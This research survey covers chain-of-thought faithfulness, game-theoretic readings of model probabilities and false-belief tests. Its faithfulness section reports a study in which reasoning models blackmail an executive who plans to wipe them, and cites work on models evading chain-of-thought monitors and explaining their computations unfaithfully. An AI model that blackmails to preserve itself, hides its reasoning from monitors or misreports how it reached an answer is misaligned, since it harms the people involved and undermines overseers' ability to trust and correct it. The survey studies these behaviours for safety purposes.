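Researchers test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the total is 408. A researcher can cut the chain after 340 and make the model answer immediately. If it still outputs 408, the answer didn't depend on the remaining text. The researcher can also change 68 to 58 and let the model continue. If it then outputs 398, it used the altered figure.

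Tamera Lanham and colleagues applied both tests to Anthropic's Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). How much the answers depended on the chains varied widely across tasks, and on most tasks the larger models' answers depended on them less. They also paraphrased the chains and found no sign that the chains' benefit came from their exact wording.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. A model that still answers 408 after reading 58 may have ignored the chain, or read it closely and corrected the slip. Another problem with inserted text is that the model might never have written it. Macar and colleagues studied this with a fictional scenario in which a model handles a company's email and learns that an executive will have it wiped that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Reasoning models sometimes blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences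 that expressed doubt, ethical concern or a wish to pause.

Inserting handwritten sentences, or sentences from other chains, had little effect on how often the models resorted to blackmail. Resampling had much larger effects, and in some cases it eliminated blackmail. In resampling, the model continues from the same point many times, and the researchers keep a sentence it generates that expresses the desired thought. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the surrounding text in about 25% of cases, compared with 11% for resampled ones. Experiments with hand-edited chains, such as the early Claude study, may therefore have underestimated how much answers depend on the text of the chain.

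Deleting a sentence may also fail to remove its point, because the model may repeat it two sentences later. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until an idea was absent from the rest of the chain, then compared the outcomes with and without it. Statements of self-preservation, in which the model puts its own survival above ethics, took one to four attempts to remove. Removing them barely changed what the models did, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 between the two sets of outcomes. For a choice between two equally likely options, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Removing sentences that laid out a plan changed the outcomes more.

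A chain of thought can mislead by naming a cause that had little effect, or by omitting one that had a large effect. Macar and colleagues don't rule out self-preservation as a cause, since it might influence the network without appearing in the text.

### The sum over chains

A model that samples its reasoning could have written many different chains in response to the same prompt. Let x be the prompt, c a chain and a an answer. The overall probability of the answer is

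p(a | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(a | x, c)

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Suppose 60% of the chains lead to a probability of 0.9 for the answer, and the other 40% lead to 0.2. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62, which no single chain displays. Smolin and Wilder found this kind of variation between passages of reasoning about the same patient.

Nobody can list all the chains, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. In this example, if they sample 100 chains and count how often the answer appears, the standard error is about 0.05. If they instead average the answer's token probability at the end of each chain, the standard error falls to about 0.03, because this removes the randomness of sampling the answer.

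The same sum can be taken partway through a chain, over all the ways in which the model might continue. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use it to define how important a step is. Let V(s) be the probability that the model will eventually give answer a, when s is the prompt and the reasoning so far. The importance of the next step, which they call its advantage, is

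A = V(s with the step added) − V(s)

Suppose that in the example a single step decides which kind of chain the model writes. Before that step, V is 0.62. With probability 0.6 the step raises V to 0.9, an advantage of 0.28, and with probability 0.4 it lowers V to 0.2, an advantage of −0.42. The average advantage is 0.6 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.42 = 0, and it is zero for any set of possible next steps. On this measure, a step matters only to the extent that it differs from what the model might have written instead.

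Du and colleagues had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, and estimated V, the probability of the final answer, at every step by having the model finish the solution 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and the probability didn't change. Later, in almost the same words, it questioned the coordinates of a point. One of the signs was in fact wrong, and this step raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

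For the smallest model without its extended thinking mode, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by clearly more than 0.1, and readers can't easily tell which ones. When language models tried to pick out these steps from the text, the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the estimates allows. Models trained for the task reached roughly half the maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones, so the text of a correct solution gives little indication of which steps mattered most.

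Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They took 100 anecdotes in which readers broadly agreed that the author had behaved badly, and added a cue that the author was not in the wrong. The model agreed with the cue's verdict 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In one response they examined, the probability stayed close to 1 throughout, including at the steps that mentioned the cue. A chain like this passes the hint test because it mentions the cue, even though none of its steps changes the answer.

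However, a flat probability doesn't prove that the model could have done without the text. In the multiplication example, a model that reliably reaches 408 by writing out the steps has a V close to 1 from the start, so every step has an advantage of about zero. Yet the same model might fail if it had to answer immediately. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage. With thinking mode on, the share of the smallest model's responses whose chance of ending correctly stayed above 50% at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Because all of the sampled completions contain further reasoning, this figure shows only that the model could reliably solve these problems by writing out its reasoning. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

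### Settling on an answer and continuing to write

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested what DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would answer without further reasoning. They interrupted each chain of thought at many points, made the model choose immediately among options A, B, C and D, and recorded the probability of each letter. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer from the activity inside the network. Finally, they used another language model, the monitor, to identify which answer, if any, the chain had indicated up to each point.

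On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain of thought, long before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved as the chain went on. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the monitor's rate of improvement differed from the probe's, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.44 and 0.23.

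They call the reasoning on easy questions "performative". Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was already over 90% before the first word. On a question about the programming language Python, however, the model favoured one answer until step 38, when it identified the question as being about Python 3. Both its text and the probe's prediction then changed to another answer.

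*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* reports a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read the answer's logits at the end of each step and found that the model often moves from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping the models once they reached the stable answer shortened their chains by up to 55%, with a negligible effect on performance.

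Calling the rest of the chain a performance goes somewhat beyond this evidence. A person who is 90% sure of an answer and checks the alternatives before committing isn't performing, even if the check changes nothing. It matters how often checking would change the answer, and Boppana and colleagues partly measured this for DeepSeek-R1. When they stopped the model on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens, which suggests that only a little of the extra text affected the answer.

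Expressions of doubt in the chain of thought are some evidence that the model is uncertain. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations appeared less than half as often per step in these responses as in the others. But these remarks don't reliably show when the model's answer changes. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to come shortly after a shift in the probe's output, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before one. Both patterns depended on how the researchers defined a shift.

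### Adding 36 and 59

Even when a written step affects the answer, it may not describe how the network carried out that step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, then tracks how internal features influence one another and the output.

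They found two paths running in parallel. One estimates that the sum is roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The network combines the two results and outputs 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got this result, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. Nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying a one. The mismatch probably arises because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had to learn to add by whatever means gave the right next token.

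The model gave this account after it had answered, so the account can't have influenced the answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the one" first, its answer of 95 might well have depended on those words. But the network would still have computed 6 + 9 by a process it didn't write down. A chain of thought can record intermediate results without showing how the network computed each one.

### Comparing internal states with the visible reasoning

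Circuit tracing is too laborious to apply to every step of a long chain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a quicker but rougher tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A network processes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, its internal state. Normally the network turns only the last layer's state into logits. The J-lens also translates the states at earlier layers into words.

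It does so by measuring how a small change to an earlier state would affect the final states at the same position and at all later ones. The average of these effects over a large sample of ordinary text gives a matrix J for each layer. For a state h, the lens then calculates

softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into logits, and norm is its usual rescaling step. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but it doesn't describe the next token. It describes what the state inclines the model to say, now or later. In the middle of a chain, a state might point strongly towards "check" while the next word on the page is "the". Each token in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction among the possible states of a layer, and the collection of these directions is called J-space.

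In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (October 2026) used J-space to compare internal states with visible reasoning. They took 2,320 chains already labelled faithful or unfaithful and divided each into five equal stretches. For each question with both kinds of chain, they subtracted the average internal state of the unfaithful chains from that of the faithful ones at each layer and stretch. They looked for the tokens whose directions best matched the difference.

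In faithful chains, the internal states leaned more towards words about the material and its evaluation, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". In unfaithful chains, words tied to the context faded early, and words about explaining and reporting took over. Wang and colleagues also mapped the written words into the same space as the internal states. On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the two followed more similar paths in faithful chains, particularly towards the end.

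A simple classifier based on these patterns averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.75 with one model's states and 0.74 with another's, where guessing would score 0.50. The best alternative method scored 0.66 and 0.64. Language models that judged the text alone averaged about 0.54, but they had only seven or eight billion parameters, and a stronger model might have done better.

The comparison is seriously limited because it mostly examines models reading chains that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues fed the finished chains to two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded their internal states as they read. For those chains, the recorded states show how a second model responds to the reasoning, not what happened in the model that wrote it. The labels are also limited, since on one of the two benchmarks they record whether the chain disclosed a hint, and on the other human experts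 assigned them. The study is good evidence that internal states contain signs of unfaithfulness that a weak reader of the text misses, but it doesn't directly compare a model's computation with that model's own account.

### Explanation or stored state?

Fazl Barez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a readable chain of thought doesn't by itself explain a model's answer. They count it as an explanation only if separate evidence shows that it matches the computation that produced the answer. The example of adding 36 and 59 supports their argument, because the model gave a fluent, plausible account of a method it hadn't used.

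Mosh Levy and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, instead regard the chain of thought as an externalised computational state. The network produces each new token from the text so far, and it could recompute from that text anything it had worked out earlier, so the sampled words are what it carries from one step to the next. They are like the tally marks a clerk keeps while counting votes. A wrong mark would make the count wrong, but the marks don't explain how she read each ballot.

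This view accounts for much of the evidence. Altering a figure in a multiplication can change the product because the figure is part of the stored state. The model can store a state without recording that a professor's opinion affected which facts it recalled. On an easy question, the model doesn't need to store anything, so what it writes may have no effect on the answer.

A chain of thought should be informative when the model can't solve the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models have difficulty hiding their reasoning on such tasks. If a problem requires more steps than the network can perform in one pass, the model has to write the intermediate results in the text. Consistent with this, when DeepSeek-R1 was forced to answer GPQA questions before it had finished reasoning,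 its answers were poor at the start and improved as it wrote. Du and colleagues also found that solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the probability of the answer, while solutions to easy school problems contained such a step less often.

Barez and colleagues could accept all of this, since evidence that a task can't be solved without the chain is the kind of separate evidence they ask for. But such evidence shows only that the text contains results the model needed. To interpret those results, one must also assume that the words carry their ordinary meaning, since the same text could have different meanings, just as a tally mark might stand for one vote or for ten. The early Claude experiments give some support for this assumption, because paraphrasing the chains did little harm.

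A chain of thought can omit influences on the answer even when the model needs it to solve the problem. For example, a model might record each intermediate result accurately but leave out that it stopped checking too early because a hint made the answer look right. As of late 2026, reading chains of thought remains a useful but incomplete way to monitor models.

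## Can token probabilities be read as bounded reasoning about other agents?

When a model playing the matching game with Anna gives "left" a probability of 0.7, that number might describe the choice of a player who reasons about Anna only a few steps ahead and with some error. Researchers have reached this reading by starting from the people who wrote the training text, from economists' models of error-prone players, and from linguists' models of speakers who anticipate their listeners. Each approach has a formula that resembles what a language model calculates. But a formula can fit a network's output without describing anything the network does, so the formula is informative only if some possible outputs would contradict it.

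### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting how a document continues requires some idea of who is writing it. If a stands for a possible author, an ideal predictor gives the next token the probability

p(next | text) = Σ_a p(a | text) · p(next | a, text)

Suppose a language model predicts a newspaper's unsigned restaurant reviews, half of them written by each of two critics. After "The curry was", the first critic writes "delicious" 80% of the time and the second 20%, so without other clues the word has a probability of 0.5. But this review opened with "I can never get enough chilli", a sentence the first critic is nine times as likely to write. The probability that she is the author is now 0.9, and the probability of "delicious" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which matches neither critic's habits. If the model then samples "delicious",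 the probability that the first critic is writing rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, and the rest of the review will mostly sound like her. As Andreas points out, a language model begins without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs and picks one up as it samples, whereas a human author has her opinions before she starts.

The equation is a rule of probability that holds for any perfect predictor of the reviews, whether or not that predictor represents critics, so Andreas looked for representations of authors inside a network. He generated an artificial encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 of its articles without author labels. A simple classifier then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's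 internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type of author, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

Evidence from larger models is less clear. Andreas describes a test of questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. When a prompt introduced the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", a model's share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions, so the model was probably adjusting to the kind of person who would be answering.

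On this account, the beliefs and the limited reasoning belong to the people who wrote the text. Andreas denies that a model trained on text by people who disagree has any beliefs of its own. The 0.7 for "left" would be an average over the kinds of player who might be writing, so it would be a forecast of text that relies on a model of agents.

Author inference also fits base models better than chatbots. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with human feedback predict text consistently worse than their base models, and that retraining them on text does not fully close the gap. A chatbot's probabilities are therefore a less reliable average over possible authors.

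### Quantal response and the softmax

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, study players who tend to choose what pays best but make errors, and who assume that everyone else does the same. In the usual version, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b))

where u(a) is the expected utility of a, and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. When λ is zero, she picks at random. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only her own choice. The formula is the softmax, with utilities in place of logits and λ in place of 1 divided by the temperature.

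In the game with Anna, let the prize be worth 1. A player who thinks Anna will go left with probability 0.6 expects 0.6 from "left" and 0.4 from "right", and she chooses "left" 70% of the time if λ is 4.2. If she thinks Anna will go left with probability 0.9, she chooses "left" 70% of the time if λ is 1.1. If both players choose "left" 70% of the time and know this about each other, they are in a quantal response equilibrium with a λ of 2.1. We can't tell from the 0.7 alone which of these players we are dealing with.

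Nor does it show that there is a player at all. Take any set of positive probabilities p(a), pick any λ above zero, and define

u(a) = log p(a) / λ

If we set u(a) = ln p(a)/λ, then exp(λu(a)) equals p(a), and the quantal response formula returns the probabilities we started with. A bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time fits the formula exactly if, with λ = 1, heads has a utility of −0.36 and tails −1.20, even though the coin has no preference for heads. Since the softmax gives every token a positive probability, we could describe any language model's output in the same way.

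To test the formula, a researcher has to set the utilities independently of the choices, for instance by offering prizes. Even that may not be enough, since Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the general theory can fit any pattern of behaviour in any such game. It can do so because it leaves open how the players' errors are distributed. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* replies that the theory strongly restricts the data once we add a few intuitive axioms, such as that players choose better options more often. For language models, a reasonable test would fix the payoffs, adopt the softmax version and require one λ to fit many games.

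The optimal policy for reward training with a KL penalty resembles quantal response, but the reward for a response during training takes the place of utility. That reward may have little to do with the prize in a game described in the prompt.

### Speakers who simulate a listener

In conversation, the meanings of words can supply the utilities. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will understand them. In the paper's example, Alice wants Bob to identify her friend among three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. She can say "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat".

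1. A literal listener takes the words at face value. "Hat" leaves one face. "Glasses" leaves two, each with probability 0.5.
2. Alice chooses utterance u for face w with a probability proportional to exp(α log P_Lit(w | u)), where P_Lit is the literal listener's probability and α is her precision. With α = 1, if her friend is the one with both items, she says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. If her friend has only glasses, she always says "glasses".
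3. Bob hears "glasses" and reasons backwards. The face with only glasses gets a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75, because Alice would probably have mentioned a hat if there had been one.

Alice is a quantal responder whose utility is the logarithm of the probability that her listener picks the right face. A researcher can calculate that utility before seeing what anyone says, so the model can turn out to be wrong. Goodman and Frank report that the model closely matched people's average judgements in an experiment where participants divided $100 between the possible answers. In several experiments, people did no better than chance on problems that needed more rounds of "she thinks that I think", though in a later one about 15% of participants seemed to manage the extra rounds.

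Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, claims that language models fit a generalised version of this picture. A bounded pragmatic speaker has two parts. A base speaker proposes things to say, and a "theory-of-mind listener" (theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others) estimates how likely the audience is to grasp the intended meaning z:

S(u | z) ∝ S_base(u | z) · L(z | u)

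Suppose Alice, out of habit, says "glasses" 80% of the time and "hat" 20% when she means the face with both. A literal listener picks that face with probability 0.5 after hearing "glasses" and 1 after hearing "hat". Multiplying Alice's habitual probabilities by these gives 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. Thinking about her listener makes Alice more likely to say "hat", but she still says "glasses" more often.

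Nguyen shows that any language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if we treat it as its own listener, because multiplying each probability by itself doesn't change which utterance is most probable. The probabilities themselves do change, with 0.7 and 0.3 becoming about 0.84 and 0.16 after squaring and rescaling. This result is nearly as uninformative as the bent coin's utilities. Nguyen concedes that the case is trivial but values it as a way of thinking about how to improve the speaker and the listener separately.

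His claim about models trained on human feedback has more content. In their KL-penalised optimum, he treats the starting model as the base speaker and the factor that depends on the reward as the listener, since the reward predicts how people will judge the response. The mathematics is correct, but calling that factor a listener is an interpretation, because the equation would be the same if the reward came from a program that checks arithmetic and didn't predict anyone's judgement.

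Nguyen also acknowledges that this listener does little. If it gives a summary 6 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether the summary is too long or inaccurate, or how a reader would interpret it. The listener is used only during training. Nguyen compares the finished model to a fast system that has stored the conclusions of a slow one. Such a model can produce considerate text without simulating anyone as it writes.

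### Testing the pragmatic speaker

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, gave Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 2,940 games in which it had to describe one of seven pieces of furniture. For each candidate description, they compared the model's probability with the RSA score, which is higher for short descriptions that single out the target. If the target is the only chair, "the chair" should score higher than "the large grey chair facing forwards".

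The two methods ranked the descriptions in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.74 when a simple rule decided which descriptions were true of which objects. Much of this agreement may come from both methods putting false descriptions near the bottom, which requires no reasoning about a listener. The scores themselves had a correlation of only 0.30, and the model generally preferred full literal descriptions to shorter ones. Changing α made little difference. Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that the model behaves like a pragmatic speaker.

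They call this model "vanilla", but the Instruct version is post-trained, so the result is evidence against Nguyen's claim about post-trained models. The evidence is weak, since they tested a single small model and collected no human descriptions to compare with. People over-describe too. Goodman and Frank note that helpful speakers will often say "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" would do, perhaps because they aren't sure the listener will draw the right conclusion.

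*Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) uses human data from similar games and finds that models' predictions miss how people's choices vary from item to item. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits a version of RSA for polite speech, in which a speaker giving feedback weighs being informative against being kind and against how she comes across. According to a summary from Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects on these trade-offs than the feedback data or the alignment method. This counts somewhat against the idea that human feedback gives a model its sense of an audience. However, fitting an RSA model assumes that there is a speaker with goals, so the fitted trade-offs can't show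 that there is one.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Alice thinks one step beyond a literal listener. In level-k models of games, a player's level is the number of such steps they take. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about anyone else, usually at random, and a level-k player makes the best reply to players of level k − 1.

The standard illustration is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33.3, a level-2 player expects 33.3 and names 22.2, and a level-3 player names 14.8. At higher levels, the guesses approach the Nash equilibrium of 0.

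In cognitive hierarchy models, a player at level k believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in proportion to how common those levels are. If there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0, a level-2 player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 40, and names two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-2 player who assumed that everyone else was at level 1 would name 22.2.

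A model can answer 22 without taking two steps of reasoning. It may have started from a reported average of about 33 for similar groups and multiplied by two-thirds once. Its training data may also have included a textbook description of the game with the usual answers. A low level needn't reflect a limit on reasoning either. Any model that can do arithmetic can work out that a level-10 player names 0.87, but that guess loses when the other players average 33. The level inferred from a player's choice therefore depends on what she expects the other players to do as well as on how many steps she can reason.

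### Three explanations of a 70/30 split

Suppose a model gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3 in a game with one other player. These probabilities may describe a noisy player for whom A is the better choice. They may describe a mixture of reasoning levels, with a 0.7 probability of acting like a level-1 player, who chooses A, and a 0.3 probability of acting like a level-2 player, who chooses B. Or they may be a forecast that 70% of people would choose A. Doubling the difference in expected payoff between A and B helps distinguish these interpretations.

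| Explanation | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around one best choice | 70/30 | 84.5/15.5 |
| Mixture of reasoning levels | 70/30 | 70/30 |
| Forecast of what people do | 70/30 | Whatever people do at the new stakes |

For the noisy player, the log-odds equal λ times the payoff difference, so doubling the difference squares the odds, from 7:3 to 49:9. The mixture stays the same as long as the larger payoffs don't change either level's best reply. The forecast depends on what people do at the higher stakes, so if 75% of them choose A, a good forecaster should move to 75/25.

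People make noisy choices too, so a forecast of their behaviour could also land near 84.5/15.5. The test is more useful in games where experiments have shown that people respond to stakes differently. Halving a model's temperature also turns any 70/30 split into 84.5/15.5, because it doubles every difference between logits, even though the game hasn't changed. A researcher who compares two models at different temperatures may therefore mistake the effect of the setting for more careful play.

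The 84.5% figure also holds only if the player's expectations about her opponent stay fixed. In the matching game, doubling the prize makes Anna more likely to choose "left", which makes "left" more attractive to her partner, which in turn makes it more attractive to Anna. If both players start from the 70% equilibrium and keep the same λ, they end up choosing "left" about 98% of the time.

A second change to the prompt, adding that the opponent will toss a coin, separates the mixture from the other two explanations more sharply. The level-2 part of the mixture would no longer be responding to a level-1 player, so both parts should choose A, the best reply to random play, and the probability of A should rise to nearly 1. A noisy player's probability of choosing A would change only to the extent that A's advantage over B changes.

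### Fitting a depth to a model's choices

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated the reasoning depth of 22 models from their play in 13 games. Their formula, a truncated quantal response equilibrium, combines noise with levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean m:

f_k = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

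A level-k player reasons about players at lower levels and has a precision of γk, so players at higher levels make fewer errors. The predicted probability of an action is the average of its probabilities across all levels. Jia and colleagues ran each game 30 times at a temperature of 1 and found the values of m and γ that best fit how often the language model chose each action. They call m the model's reasoning level.

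OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest estimates in most games. In one game taken from earlier experiments, 17 of the models scored above the human participants. But a model's estimate varied widely from game to game.

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperation game, high payoff | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.14 | 1.67 |
| o1 | 4.74 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 4.23 | 3.35 |
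| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 4.23 | 2.72 |

Reasoning depth is not a stable property of a network, since o1's depth is nearly five steps in one game and close to zero in another. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning also had erratic effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus's depth from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game.

One problem is that a single proportion can't determine two parameters. Suppose A is worth one point more than B whatever the other player does. A mean level of 1 with γ = 1.07 and a mean level of 3 with γ = 0.30 both predict that the model will choose A 70% of the time. Jia and colleagues fitted both parameters separately for each game. In a symmetric game with two actions, whether a model counts as a shallow but careful thinker or a deep but careless one therefore depends partly on the fitting procedure. Fitting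 a single depth across many games would remove much of this freedom, but it would fit each game less well.

A low estimate of reasoning depth can also reflect a model's preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in this framework a player at any depth above 0 defects more often than not. At depth 0, the formula predicts that a player cooperates half the time, which is the closest it can get to a model that always cooperates. A model that training has made cooperative would therefore appear unable to reason, even if it could.

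The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty. With 30 runs, an observed share of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a study of this size would often miss a real change from 70% to 84.5%. Reading the token probabilities would avoid this sampling error for a model that answers immediately. If the model reasons first, estimating its overall probability of each action would still require sampling many chains of thought.

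Jia and colleagues also gave the models personas. GPT-4o's estimated level was about 0.27 higher when the persona was a woman. We might expect this if the model were imitating the sort of person in the prompt, as author inference suggests, and it would be odd if the level measured a fixed capacity. But they tested 22 persona features for each model, so about one per model would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance.

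A fitted depth is a fair summary of whether one model's choices in a game look more like careful, many-step play than another's. It can't show that the network took those steps, and it can't rule out that the network remembered the solution.

### Limits of a different kind

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that even where models and people can both be described as bounded reasoners, their limits differ in kind. People typically think only one or two steps ahead, even with plenty of time and paper, and behavioural economists attribute this to causes such as limited working memory, emotion and lapses of attention. Teo says that a language model can often retrieve the solution to a famous game from its training data. A reasoning model that calculates the answer is limited by its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and what it was trained on.

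Teo's May 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments. Teo treats human play as a classical solution plus a correction, δ, that arises because people can't carry out the full calculation. For games with well-known solutions, Teo predicts that δ is close to zero in language models.

The studies Teo collects only partly support this. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, models choose numbers closer to the Nash equilibrium than people do. But in one study of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. The classical solution is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were, even though the prisoner's dilemma is a standard textbook game. Teo also accepts level-k or quantal response as the classical solution where Nash equilibrium is implausible, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

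The narrower claim, that the limits have different causes, is more convincing, and it can be tested. If computing budget limits a model, the depth of its play should grow with the budget and hardly change with the description of its opponent. Human departures from the classical solution should be larger against a named opponent than against an anonymous crowd. Teo also expects people's departures to persist when the game is reworded, and a model's imitation of those departures to change with the wording. This test is less clear-cut, because Teo lists sensitivity to wording among the possible causes of the human departures.

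None of these tests works if the answer was in the model's training data. Teo therefore proposes using new games, and searching the main public training datasets for their payoffs and names before any model plays them. Varying what the model is told about the other players would also help. If a model names 22 when told it is playing a group of students, but 0 when told the other players are perfect reasoners, the 22 reflects an estimate of the students' limits rather than a limit in the model's own reasoning.

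## What do false-belief tests show once recall of known examples is controlled for?

Language models can also pass tests of theory of mind by recalling published answers. The best known tests are false-belief tests, which ask for a prediction of what a person who is mistaken about the facts will do. Predicting what a well-informed person will do takes little insight into her mind, because she will act as the facts suggest. If she is mistaken, her behaviour follows from what she believes, so a prediction based on the facts will be wrong.

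### Two stories for children

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the unexpected-transfer test in 1983. In its most familiar version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The tester asks a child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. A child who ignores what Sally saw will say the box, because that is where the marble is.

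In 1987, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer added a test with a mislabelled container. A child learns that a crayon box contains sweets. To pass, the child has to say that someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find crayons.

We learn something about a child who passes partly because she has probably never heard the story before. A language model's training data almost certainly contains the story many times, since textbooks, articles and websites retell both tests along with the answers. Giving "basket" a high probability at the end of the Sally story lowers a base model's pretraining loss, whether or not the network represents anything about Sally.

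A model might pass a false-belief test by recalling a particular story and its answer, or by recalling a pattern that solves every story of that type, such as "if someone leaves and an object moves, name the place where it was before". Changing the names and objects makes it harder to rely on a remembered story, but the pattern still gives the right answer. To detect use of the pattern, a researcher has to keep the features that trigger it and change what the character believes.

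### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, argued that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict language. He tested models on 40 new tasks, half of each type. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks in August 2021, and the models' training data ended by September 2021, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them. In the first version of the study, davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, solved 90% of the tasks.

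In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. After "She believes that the bag is full of", the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. After "John thinks that the cat is in the", the model gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

Ullman (2023) replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which changed details of these two stories. Each change made the original answer wrong, but the model kept giving it.

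| What Ullman changed | Model's answer about the character's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The old container | 94% |
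| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | The old container | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | The old container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The old container | 99% |

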